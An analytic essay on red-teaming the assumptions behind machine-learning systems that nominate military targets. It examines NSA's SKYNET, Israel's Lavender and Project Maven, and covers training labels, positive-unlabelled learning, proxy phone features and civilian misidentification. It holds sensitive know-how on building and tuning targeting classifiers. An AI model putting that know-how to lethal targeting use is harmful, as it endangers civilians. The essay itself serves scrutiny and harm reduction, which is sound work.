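# Checking the Assumptions Behind AI Systems That Nominate Military Targets

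## What is a key assumptions check, and what is there to check in a targeting model?

To help choose what to attack, some armed forces use software that scores people, buildings or vehicles by how closely they resemble known military targets. Staff then put forward the highest scorers as candidates for a strike. This step is called target nomination, and it happens before anyone has verified the case or approved an attack. Before the software scores any cases, people decide which past cases count as examples of a target, which measurable signs the software may use, how many mistakes they will accept and how high a score must be for nomination. A mistake in any of these decisions affects every nomination that depends on it, and an officer who reviews nominations one at a time is unlikely to notice it.

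Intelligence analysts bring such decisions into the open with a key assumptions check, in which they write down what must be true for a judgment to hold and then test each item. A red team, a group that challenges a plan, judgment or system from outside the team that produced it, can run the same check on a targeting model.

### The check and its four steps

The key assumptions check has roots in the CIA of the 1990s, when Douglas MacEachin headed the agency's analysis. Earlier in his career, arms-control officials had told him bluntly which intelligence helped them and which did not. As Gartin recalls in *Remembrance* (2021), MacEachin turned to the work of two colleagues, Richards Heuer and Jack Davis. He promoted an approach called "linchpin analysis", which Davis describes in his introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts had to spell out each linchpin,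 an assumption on which their argument rested. MacEachin wanted a muscular word because many of his analysts disliked academic ones such as "hypothesis".

US agencies took up methods of this sort much more widely after wrongly judging that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction (WMD). *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists the key assumptions check among the four most common, but reports that the agencies had made little effort to measure whether any of these methods improves analysis. The check is needed because people look for evidence that fits what they already think, and groups discourage dissent, so an assumption can steer a conclusion for years without anyone stating it. Even a question can contain an unstated assumption. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a Defense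 Intelligence Agency training manual, lists "Where is the WMD in Iraq?", which presupposes that the weapons exist, among its examples of badly framed questions.

That manual was a companion to an older one, the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, which contains the standard instructions for the check. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the method, gives four steps:

1. Analysts write down their current judgment where the whole group can see it.
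2. They list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgment to be valid.
3. They challenge each premise, asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. They cut the list down to the premises that really must hold, and consider what information would overturn each of them.

To challenge a premise, analysts can ask how confident the group is in it and why, whether it could have been true in the past but be less so now, and whether the judgment would change much if it proved wrong. The check is most useful at the start of a project, but analysts can also run it before they finalise a judgment, or when a group has worked on a problem so long that its members have stopped questioning the basics.

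The CIA illustrates the check with the hunt for the sniper who shot people around Washington in 2002. Investigators were looking for a white man with military training who was acting alone and driving a white van. That description contains five assumptions, some much better supported than others. It was highly likely, but not certain, that the sniper was a man and acting alone. He was likely to be white, but ruling out everyone else carried some risk. Military training was possible, but the evidence did not justify dropping untrained suspects. A credible eyewitness had reported the van, but more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the Washington suburbs. The sniper turned out to be a Black man who had an accomplice and drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice, so three of the five assumptions were false.

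The example is weakened by the fact that the people who chose it knew how the case ended. A check in 2002 would not have identified the sniper. At best, it would have kept the police from using "white" and "van" as filters that let a Caprice through. The example is still useful because the van clue could fail in two ways. The witness could be wrong, and even if the witness was right, the police could learn very little about any one vehicle from a description that fit 70,000 of them. Both problems recur on a larger scale when a computer does the filtering.

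### From labelled examples to a nomination

The computer's filter is usually a classifier, a model that learns from examples to assign cases to categories. The examples are past cases, each with a training label that gives its category, such as "known operative". Somebody has to supply those labels from interrogations, old files, a keyword search or an analyst's opinion, and the model cannot distinguish good labels from bad ones.

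The builders next choose features, the measurable facts about each case. For a person, these might include how often they change phones, where they travel and whom they call. No sensor can measure membership of an armed group, so the builders use proxy features, signs that stand in for membership much as the white van stood in for the sniper. In training, the model learns which combinations of features separate the labelled operatives from other people. Often nobody has confirmed who those other people are. Training on known positives and a large group of unknown status, with no confirmed negatives, is called positive-unlabelled learning. Any operative not yet identified is in the unknown group, along with shopkeepers and nurses.

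Once trained, the model gives every case in the population a score. A score of 80 can be read as an 80 percent chance of being a target only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the cases with that score are targets. Otherwise, the scores can at most rank the cases. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and the system nominates the cases that score above it. Software that searches drone video works in much the same way. People label vehicles or buildings in old footage, the model learns visual patterns from them, and the software draws a box on an analyst's screen around any new object that scores high enough.

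In a normal targeting process, nomination comes early. Analysts should then verify that the candidate is what the model suggests, lawyers should review whether an attack would be lawful, and a commander should weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage before approving it. These later stages can catch a wrong nomination, but only if the reviewers bring independent evidence. A reviewer who looks only at the score and the features behind it will find the same person suspicious for the same reasons as the model did.

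Several different numbers describe how often a classifier goes wrong, and people easily mistake one for another. Suppose a model scores 10,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of real targets in the population, 100 in 10,000, or 1 percent. The miss rate is the share of real targets that the model fails to flag, 20 in 100, or 20 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags, 99 in 9,900, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of flagged people who are real targets, 80 in 179, or about 45 percent.

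This model wrongly flags only one non-target in a hundred, yet more than half of the people it flags are not targets, because non-targets outnumber targets by 99 to 1. An "error rate" therefore means little until one knows what it is a share of. If 10 percent of the flagged people are errors, precision is 90 percent, but the miss rate and the false-positive rate are still unknown. The table also depends on someone knowing who the 100 real targets are. In a war that knowledge is usually partial, and it tends to come from the same files that supplied the labels.

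### SKYNET, Lavender and Maven

Public knowledge of real systems is uneven. Three systems come up repeatedly below, and there is a different kind of evidence for each.

SKYNET was a project of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces twenty top-secret slides, dated June 5, 2012, that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. In the slides, NSA staff ask whether they can start from a handful of phones that belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders and find other phones in Pakistan that "behave similarly". They worked from metadata, the records of phone use without the content of calls. In a second presentation, also in The Intercept's *SKYNET* material, analysts triage the output of the automated analysis. The Intercept (2015) reported that the system had singled out an Al Jazeera journalist, and the NSA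 declined to answer detailed questions about the system. The slides are about as good evidence of method as outsiders ever get, since they are the agency's own working documents, but they are much weaker evidence of consequences. The NSA staff call their results preliminary, and they are encouraged that the top scorers include phones the agency had already "tasked", or marked for collection. That suggests a search for people to watch, and the slides mention no strike. The title of Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* therefore goes well beyond what the slides can support.

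Lavender is an Israeli system for rating people in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023 and had used AI to generate targets. By their account, the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. In earlier wars, they said, an officer had to "incriminate" each human target individually by cross-checking the evidence that the person was a senior operative and then establishing where he lived and when he was at home. That was feasible for a few dozen names. Once the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank, Lavender automated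 most of this work, and officers received approval to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this. In its reply to *The Guardian*, it describes Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It also says that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess proportionality.

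Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with an earlier account from inside the military. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lectured on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Other parts of the reply are compatible with the officers' story. A list of nominations is not a list of confirmed targets, and a directive can require checks that officers under pressure skip. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an international-law blog post comparing the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

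The existence of such a scoring tool therefore seems well established. The account of how officers used it after October 2023 rests on six people whom outsiders cannot question. Some of them defended the system, which makes it less likely that the whole account was motivated by grievance, but their testimony cannot replace records. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used its digital tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

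Project Maven is the best documented of the three as an institution, because the US government announced it. Its founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), is public. The team's first task was to find objects in millions of hours of video, and the Department of Defense reported that year that the team was starting with 38 classes of object. Maven has since grown into a wider programme. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes the programme from its main software platform, Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. The platform combines many sources of data (179 at one US command in 2024) and displays the objects that AI models have detected. On the same screen, a user can validate a detection, compare the aircraft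 or weapons available for a strike, order the strike and watch the result. According to CSIS, US forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

CSIS drew on official demonstrations, press reports, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents, so much of the detail comes from people with an interest in the platform's success. Its explainer gives performance figures for speed and staffing, but not the share of detections that were wrong. DefenseScoop (2026) calls the agencies in charge "largely tight-lipped". Maven's vision models label objects, whereas SKYNET and Lavender rate people by their resemblance to known members of a group.

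A red team could still start the check the same way for all of them, by writing down the judgment that the cases above the threshold are targets and that the mistakes among them are few enough to act on the list. That judgment depends on four premises. The labels must be right, so that the examples behind the model really were lawful targets. The features must track hostile status itself, and not a job, a family tie or a habit that many civilians share. The error rate must hold for the population the system is now scoring, and somebody must have knowingly accepted the number of people it puts at risk. The evidence must justify the threshold, even when commanders want more targets than the evidence supports.

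## What do the training labels assume about who is a lawful target?

A model trained on a list of "known operatives" learns to find people who resemble those on it. If the list contains fighters, paymasters and ministry clerks, the model learns patterns from all three. Even if its scores are perfectly calibrated, a score of 80 means only an 80 percent chance that the person belongs on the list, and the list may not match the people an army may lawfully attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states may come to treat such probabilities as a substitute for legal assessment.

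### Whom an army may attack

In a war between a state and an armed group, the state's forces may attack the group's fighters, but they may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. The treaties do not define who is a member of an armed group. The best-known attempt to do so is Melzer's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, published in 2009 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. The guidance counts as members only people with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of fighting. They may be attacked for as long as they hold that role.

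Everyone else outside the state's forces is a civilian, and a civilian loses protection only by participating directly in hostilities. An act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions: it is likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy; it causes that harm directly; and its purpose is to help one side against the other. The civilian is unprotected for as long as the act lasts, including preparation and the journey there and back.

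Intelligence files do not sort people this way. An analyst could find any of the following people in a file and reasonably type "operative":

| Person | Why a file might list him | Status under the ICRC guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a rocket squad | Name on a brigade roster | Targetable while he keeps the role |
| Paymaster or propagandist for the armed wing | Salary records, intercepted calls | Civilian, unless the job also includes direct participation |
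| Man who left the armed wing years ago | Old roster | Civilian again |
| Farmer who once planted a bomb | A neighbour's interrogation | Targetable only during that act |
| Rescue worker employed by the group's government | Ministry payroll | Civilian, unless he also fights |

Not all armed forces accept the ICRC's reading. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts it with the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, which allows attacks on people who formally or functionally belong to a hostile armed group, largely regardless of their job in it. On that view, the paymaster may be a lawful target.

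Israel's published definition is also broader than the ICRC's. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says its procedures allow strikes on members of an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", and on people who directly participate in hostilities. The statement does not require members to have a combat function, but it does name the military wing, and a clerk or rescue worker employed by a Hamas ministry does not belong to that wing merely by having the job. A label that covers all such employees is therefore too broad even by Israel's definition, so a red team can object to it without first settling the dispute over the ICRC's definition.

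Israel's High Court took a different approach in 2006. According to the ICRC, it held that members of independent Palestinian armed groups were legally civilians, but that someone who joins such a group and commits a chain of hostile acts loses immunity for the whole chain, including the short rests between acts. Applying that test requires evidence of what a particular person has been doing, which a one-word label does not record.

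Some cases are hard under any definition. Ynet's *Gaza's civil defense spokesman is a Hamas terrorist* reports that in June 2025 the IDF said captured documents proved that Mahmoud Bassal, the spokesman of Gaza's civil defence service, was an active Hamas operative. The news agency JNS reported that, according to the files, he joined Hamas in January 2005 and served in a battalion of its Gaza City Brigade, and that the IDF accused him of a central part in Hamas propaganda. If the files are genuine and up to date, Bassal meets Israel's definition. Under the ICRC's definition, he would still be a civilian if he did only propaganda work, and a record of him joining in 2005 does not show what he was doing twenty years later. A red team therefore could not assume that every rescue worker on the list was there by mistake, but one spokesman's file is not evidence about his colleagues.

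### Seven phones and a keyword

The SKYNET slides that The Intercept published are unusually specific about labels. The NSA team had seven positive examples, each a phone number paired with the identity number of a SIM card. All seven came to the team already labelled as belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The slides do not explain how the agency determined this.

To test a model, the team left out one of the seven pairs, trained on the other six, and checked whether the model could pick out the missing one. The team repeated this for each pair. For contrast, it used phones drawn at random from Pakistan (100,000 in one experiment) and assumed that their users were "nontargets".

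That assumption does little harm in training. If 1,000 of the roughly 55 million phones in the search had belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would have contained about two of them. The seven positives are much weaker evidence. Missing one more of them raises the miss rate by 14 percentage points, and all seven belonged to couriers the agency had found.

The team then looked for more examples by searching an archive of NSA reports for those from one office that contained the word "courier" and collecting the phone numbers in them. It kept only mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. But a phone mentioned in a report could have belonged to a courier, his brother, or someone the analysts had investigated and cleared. Nothing in the slides suggests that anyone read the reports to find out whose it was.

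The travel filter makes the training circular, because the model also measured travel. A courier who rarely moved would drop out of the training data, while a frequent traveller whose number appeared in a report for some other reason would stay in. The model would then learn the analysts' existing idea of how a courier travels.

With the extra labels, the reported false-positive rate fell from 0.18 to 0.008 percent at a setting that missed half the couriers. It is unclear from the slides whether the added phone numbers were also used as test cases. If they were, part of the improvement came from testing the model on phones that the team had selected for their travel. Among the 500 top-ranked phones, the number that the agency had already marked for collection rose from 5 to 21, but those marks reflect the agency's earlier suspicions and are not independent proof. A third measure, based on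 how high the known couriers ranked, got slightly worse.

"Courier" is also not a legal category. Someone carrying the order for tomorrow's ambush is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, but someone carrying family letters or money probably isn't. The label may have been good enough for choosing phones to monitor, but using it to nominate people for attack would require much more evidence.

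The label can also spread from one model to the next. One slide lists Ahmed Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom the system singled out, as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He has denied belonging to either. If analysts had added his phone to the positive training examples, the next model would have learned from the habits of a reporter who travels to interview militants.

### What "Hamas operative" meant in Lavender's data

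The evidence about Lavender's labels comes mainly from one person, a source who had worked with the military data science team that trained the system. He told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants, and civil defence workers. He argued that even someone who thought these people deserved to be attacked should worry that training on their communications would lead the system to pick out other civilians with similar habits.

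Another source described the boundary as vague, and asked whether a man who helps Hamas without drawing a salary, or one who has left, counts as an operative. A senior officer, identified as B., said that the definition of an operative was at times broader, and that the machine then flagged police officers and civil defence personnel. In *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Andersin treats this as an expansion of the category and argues that it undermines the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. B.'s remark is hard to interpret, though, because he was also talking about lowering the score needed for nomination. Either change would bring in more civilians, and a red team would need to know which had occurred.

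Loose labels can also make a system look accurate. According to Abraham, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its selections and found that 90 percent were correct about "affiliation with Hamas". If the checkers interpreted affiliation broadly, they would have counted a rescue worker on the Hamas payroll as a correct result. Elsewhere, the same article describes the other 10 percent as people who did not belong to the military wing, which implies a stricter standard of membership in that wing. The two standards could produce very different accuracy figures from the same sample.

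The IDF maintains that Lavender is a database, not a list of confirmed targets, that analysts have already assessed the intelligence behind it, and that the military regularly verifies the data. This answer is reasonable up to a point, because a search tool can use a broad label safely if an analyst then uses fresh evidence to decide whether each person is a lawful target. But Abraham's sources say that for junior suspects the only check was often whether the target was a man. In its statement, the IDF also doesn't say what "operative" means in the database or whether ministry staff are in it.

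Human Rights Watch notes that Israel's military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups and detained people merely for being members. It warns that using similar definitions to train Lavender would bias its scores in the same way, though it does not claim that the system's trainers used the military's own.

### Learning from known positives alone

An army has few confirmed examples of people who are not militants, which makes training difficult even if its examples of militants are good. Positive-unlabelled learning is appealing because it does not require confirmed non-militants. Human Rights Watch recognised this method in the Unit 8200 officer's 2023 lecture. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak also believes that Lavender uses it, as he says in Woodcock and Rehak's *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about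 their research. Andersin instead describes Lavender as ordinary supervised learning, in which every training example has a label. Outsiders have not seen the code, so they can only infer the exact method.

The standard mathematics comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, who were trying to complete a database of proteins. Their starting point is a model that learns to separate labelled cases from unlabelled ones. For a person with features x, it estimates the chance that he is on the list of known targets, when the question is whether he is a target at all. To be on the list, he must be a target and the agency must have identified him, so:

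P(labelled given x) = P(target given x) × P(labelled given target and x)

Now assume that every target had the same chance, c, of ending up on the list, whatever his features. The last term is then just c, and dividing by it gives the correction:

P(target given x) = P(labelled given x) / c

If an agency has identified one fighter in five, c is 0.2. If the model then gives a man a 10 percent chance of being on the list, his chance of being a fighter is 50 percent, because most fighters are not on the list. Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the model's output over known positives that they kept out of training. In an artificial dataset where the true value was 0.2, they got 0.1928 from 20 such cases.

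The correction assumes that everyone on the list is a target. Lavender's trainers broke this assumption if they included ordinary rescue workers. The correction also assumes that the known targets are a random sample of all targets, which statisticians call "selected completely at random". When both assumptions hold, dividing by c doesn't change how people are ranked, so a system that only ranks people can skip the correction.

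Even then, the method cannot always recover how many targets there are. Elkan and Noto note that the base rate cannot be estimated when the positives come from a separate source rather than from a random sample of the whole population. SKYNET's data had that form because the team received its couriers from elsewhere and drew the other phones separately.

### Why known militants are not a random draw

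An agency finds the people it is already watching, such as commanders who use phones it can intercept, men whose relatives it has interrogated, and residents of districts where it has informants. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, report that most positive-unlabelled data has this sort of bias, since labelled cases may be easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Bekker and Davis's survey, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), gives the example of sick people, whose chance of seeing a doctor and getting a diagnosis depends on their income and how bad their symptoms are.

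In an invented example, 1,000 men live in a heavily watched district and 9,000 live elsewhere. In each place one man in ten is a fighter, so there are 100 fighters in the watched district and 900 outside it. The agency has identified 55 of the 100 and 45 of the 900. It has identified 100 of the 1,000 fighters overall, so c is 0.1.

A model that uses the district as a feature will estimate that 5.5 percent of men in the watched district are on the list, compared with 0.5 percent elsewhere. Dividing both by 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of being a fighter in the watched district and 5 percent outside it, but the true figure is 10 percent in both. The ranking will also be wrong, with many civilians in the watched district near the top and most of the fighters, who live elsewhere, near the bottom.

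The known militants used to train Lavender may have been more senior than the people it was used to find. B. told Abraham that the army did not know who the junior operatives were, because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. In the lecture, the Unit 8200 officer credited the earlier tool with finding commanders of missile squads. If so, the model learned how senior militants behave, and the army then used it to find tens of thousands of junior ones. A junior fighter may have few contacts and no reason to change phones every few months. This evidence is circumstantial because the composition of the list is secret, but it bears directly on the assumption the method depends on most.

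Known positives can also differ from current ones over time, because conditions change or an adversary adapts (Hammoudeh, 2020). Fighters who learn that the army tracked their comrades by phone have good reason to behave differently from those comrades.

Statisticians can partly correct for this by replacing the single c with a separate chance of being labelled for each kind of person, called the propensity score. In the example, dividing 5.5 percent by 0.55 and 0.5 percent by 0.05 gives the correct 10 percent in both districts. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* explains that this works when the labelling process is understood but requires further assumptions when it is not. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for a possible bias improved their classifiers even when they did not know how the labelling worked. An army would still have to estimate what share of each kind of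 fighter it had failed to notice, and its own files are poor evidence for that.

### How a few wrong labels change the model

Wrong names on the list cause a different problem. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one sign is a burst of phone calls in the minutes after an explosion. 10 percent of fighters show it, along with 80 percent of civil defence workers, whose job is to respond to explosions, and 4 percent of everyone else. Fighters and civil defence workers are so few that the share in the whole population stays close to 4 percent.

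| Civil defence workers among the positives | Positives who show the sign | Compared with the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.5 times as common |
| One in twenty | 13.5% | 3.4 times as common |
| One in five | 24% | 6 times as common |

In the last row, 80 percent of the positives show the sign at a rate of 10 percent and the other 20 percent show it at a rate of 80 percent, so the combined rate is 8 + 16 = 24 percent. This makes the sign look more than twice as incriminating, even though fighters' behaviour has not changed.

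The effect on one person can be large. In a simple model that multiplies a person's odds by the figure for each sign he shows, a man whose other signs put him at 10 percent would rise to about 22 percent with clean labels, and to 40 percent if a fifth of the positives were rescue workers. This could happen to someone who isn't a rescue worker, such as an ambulance driver, a reporter, or a father calling around to check that his children are safe.

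A more flexible model might learn two separate patterns, one for fighters and one for rescue workers. That would spare some of the bystanders, but the model would then nominate rescue workers based on behavior typical of their job. Correct labels can cause the same problem. If a man fights at night and drives a rescue truck by day, the label "operative" is accurate, but much of his phone record reflects his day job.

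It is not known how far this happened with Lavender. The source did not say what share of the data civil defence workers made up, so the one in five used here is only an illustration. Other sources told Abraham that the system did wrongly flag police and civil defence workers because they communicated in similar ways to known operatives. Contaminated labels would produce that error, but clean labels could too if these workers and operatives use their phones in similar ways.

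### Testing the labels

A red team can learn a good deal about the labels without access to the model's code. It would start by asking for blind relabelling, in which different analysts reread a sample of the files without seeing the original label or the model's score. The sample includes people who were never on the list, so that the analysts don't expect the answer always to be "operative". For each file, they should record the facts that matter in law and how they know them: which organisation the person belongs to, what he does there, and whether he still does it. They also need a "cannot tell" option, since the law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt.

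The team would then compare the analysts' answers. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is very common. If two analysts each call 90 percent of the files "operative", they would agree on 82 percent of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the analysts agree on 88 percent of the files, kappa is only 0.33 (0.06 / 0.18). The team should ask for kappa separately for each group, because analysts may agree easily about brigade commanders and hardly at all about ministry staff. High agreement doesn't prove the labels are correct, because two analysts can read the same bad report and reach the same wrong conclusion.

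For that reason, every label needs a source and a date. A red team would look for labels based on a single informant, a keyword search, an earlier model's output or an old roster that nobody has rechecked. It would also ask who approved the definition. The same records would show how the agency came to know each person, which it needs to know to estimate the bias towards people under surveillance. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) proposes a statistical test for that bias that compares the real labels with artificial ones satisfying the random-draw assumption.

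Reading a random sample of unlabelled files would be more direct. Elkan and Noto had such a check for their protein data, because earlier manual work had found 348 real positives among 4,906 unlabelled records. But if 1 percent of a population are fighters, a sample of 1,000 files would contain only about ten, and the analysts would have to recognise them.

In the last test, the team removes the disputed groups (ministry staff and civil defence workers) from the positives, retrains the model with every other setting unchanged, and compares the two lists of nominations. If analysts have confirmed that the removed people are civilians, the team should label them as negatives rather than return them to the unlabelled pool, since the model can learn from confirmed negatives. Any change in the training data will change the list somewhat, so the team also needs to retrain the model with the same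 number of positives removed at random. If removing the disputed groups changes many more names than the random removal does, the nominations that changed depended on the loose definition, and analysts should review them before anyone acts on them.

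## What can calling patterns, contacts and movements show about a person?

The model has records of where phones went, which numbers they called and when they went silent. Even if everyone on the training list is correctly labelled a fighter, these records don't show anyone fighting. Judging from them that a particular man is a lawful target takes three inferences.

The first inference, from device to person, is that the man now carrying the phone is the man in the file. The second, from behaviour to association, is that someone who calls and travels this way is in contact with the armed group. The third, from association to hostile role, is that he fights for the group and isn't a member's cousin, doctor or interviewer. Suppose the right man holds the phone in 90 percent of nominations, 80 percent of those men are in contact with the group, and 60 percent of those contacts are fighters.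 All three inferences are then correct in only about 43 percent of nominations (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6), and the model's score does not show which inference failed in the others.

### The signs on record

The NSA's slides describe two ways of looking for couriers. In one presentation that The Intercept published, analysts start with a courier's route, as the targets had described it, and look for phones that made the same journey. They ask who travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who else was nearby. Among those travellers, they look for unusual behaviour, such as often switching off a phone, or calls that link the traveller to a suspect directly or through one other person.

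The experiment with the seven known couriers looked for different people who used phones in similar ways, rather than tracing calls outward from known suspects. In slides that The Intercept also published, the team describes computing 80 features for each phone, covering its daily pattern, social network and travel. Its most accurate model used only the features that the slides group as "outgoing".

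No comparable list exists for Lavender. The closest is *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published under a pen name. Human Rights Watch identifies its author as Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200. Abraham reports that the book describes a "target machine" with "hundreds and thousands" of features and gives a few examples, such as membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. But the book never mentions Lavender, so these are features its author proposed, and nobody outside the military can confirm that Lavender used them.

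| Sign | Source | A civilian who might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular trips between Peshawar and Lahore | SKYNET | Lorry driver, reporter |
| Low use, incoming calls only | SKYNET | Someone who cannot afford call credit |
| Frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets | SKYNET | Trader who uses two networks |
| New phone every few months | 2021 book | Someone whose phones keep breaking |
| Frequent changes of address | 2021 book | Displaced family |
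| WhatsApp group shared with a known militant | 2021 book | Neighbour, relative, former classmate |

Designers may not think of the innocent explanation for a pattern. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, an article on the ICRC's law blog, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. A red team with local knowledge could remove that sign from the system's list of features, but only if it was listed. According to Sariel's book, people choose the first features and the machine later identifies others by itself. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2025 report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, warns that such systems may find correlations their designers never intended.

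### Whose phone is it?

B., the senior officer who spoke to Abraham, said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had changed hands. A target would give his phone to his son, his older brother "or just a random man", and the army would bomb that person at home with his family. Another source said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, give them to a friend or a wife, or lose them. Lavender also flagged people whose name and nickname matched an operative's. In those cases, the record was linked to the wrong person even if he had owned his phone for years.

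Sharing was probably common before the war as well. Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions, according to figures that Human Rights Watch cites from the territory's telecommunications ministry, for about 2.3 million residents. Many of those residents were small children, but a good many adults still had no subscription of their own.

Abraham's sources said that for junior suspects, officers checked only that the target was male. That check would catch a phone a man had passed to his wife, but not one he had passed to his son. B. remarked that it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one, which suggests that officers were listening to whoever was using the phone. If so, they could sometimes have tested the suspect's identity directly by comparing the voice with an earlier recording of him, though the army may have had no such recordings of junior men it had not tracked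 before the war. The IDF's stated rule that an analyst must independently verify each target would also catch many of these errors wherever analysts followed it.

The NSA knew of the problem a decade earlier, since its instructions told analysts to look for signs that people were sharing a handset. Unlike most other signs a model might use, swapping phones raises the owner's score while making it less certain that the agency still knows who the owner is.

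Phone records can also give the wrong location for a correctly identified person. A separate Israeli tool called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly used phone locations to alert officers when a marked person entered his family's home. Phones are usually located by estimating their position from nearby cell towers or by obtaining their GPS data. Human Rights Watch argues that neither method is accurate enough for a precision attack. In Gaza, power cuts and damage to the phone network made cell-tower estimates less accurate.

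### A journalist who travelled like a courier

Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages. He later recalled that in 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette with bin Laden's voice on it. A reporter who meets militants, collects a tape and returns to his office makes the same kind of trip as a courier, so his phone records will look like a courier's.

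The NSA team found that the highest-scoring phone to travel to Peshawar and Lahore belonged to "PROB" (apparently "probably") Zaidan. He did have contact with al-Qaeda, but as a reporter. Peter Bergen, a journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, told The Intercept that by this standard any journalist who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) made a similar objection, pointing out that reporters in Pakistan routinely interview the Taliban.

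The slide gives Zaidan's number on a terrorist watch list, so the government probably had a file on him before SKYNET singled him out. An analyst who saw both the file and the SKYNET score might treat them as two separate pieces of evidence. But if the file, like the score, was based on his travel and contacts, the analyst would be counting the same evidence twice.

A high score could still have been useful to an agency hunting bin Laden. In 2010, bin Laden worried that someone might be tracking journalists who came to meet him, "especially Ahmad Zaydan". Watching a reporter to find his sources raises serious objections, but it requires much less certainty about the reporter than attacking him does.

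Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to kill. A federal judge dismissed his claim as speculative because he had not pointed to anyone on SKYNET's list whom the United States had attacked. In August 2025 Zaidan became media adviser to Syria's president. Jordan Daily reports that analysts saw the appointment as a possible opening to the Muslim Brotherhood, or at least to one of its former figures. Zaidan had denied belonging to the Brotherhood, and past membership would not make him an al-Qaeda courier.

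Lavender's users said it sometimes flagged less prominent people in the same position, such as militants' relatives, who naturally talk to militants, and police and civil defence workers. Correctly labelled training data would not necessarily have prevented these errors. Andersin, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that indicators like these can catch civilians whose lives overlap with a militant's by coincidence. But a brother's contact with a fighter isn't coincidental, and it will still appear however much data the army collects.

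### Signature strikes

Before anyone reported a system like Lavender, the United States was carrying out "signature strikes". These were drone attacks on people whose names it did not know but whose behaviour matched a pattern, or signature, that it associated with militants. A signature could be as specific as loading a mortar or as loose as being a man of fighting age in a certain area. A SIPRI background paper on bias (2024) cites research by Kevin Jon Heller and Sarah Shoker on the looser kind.

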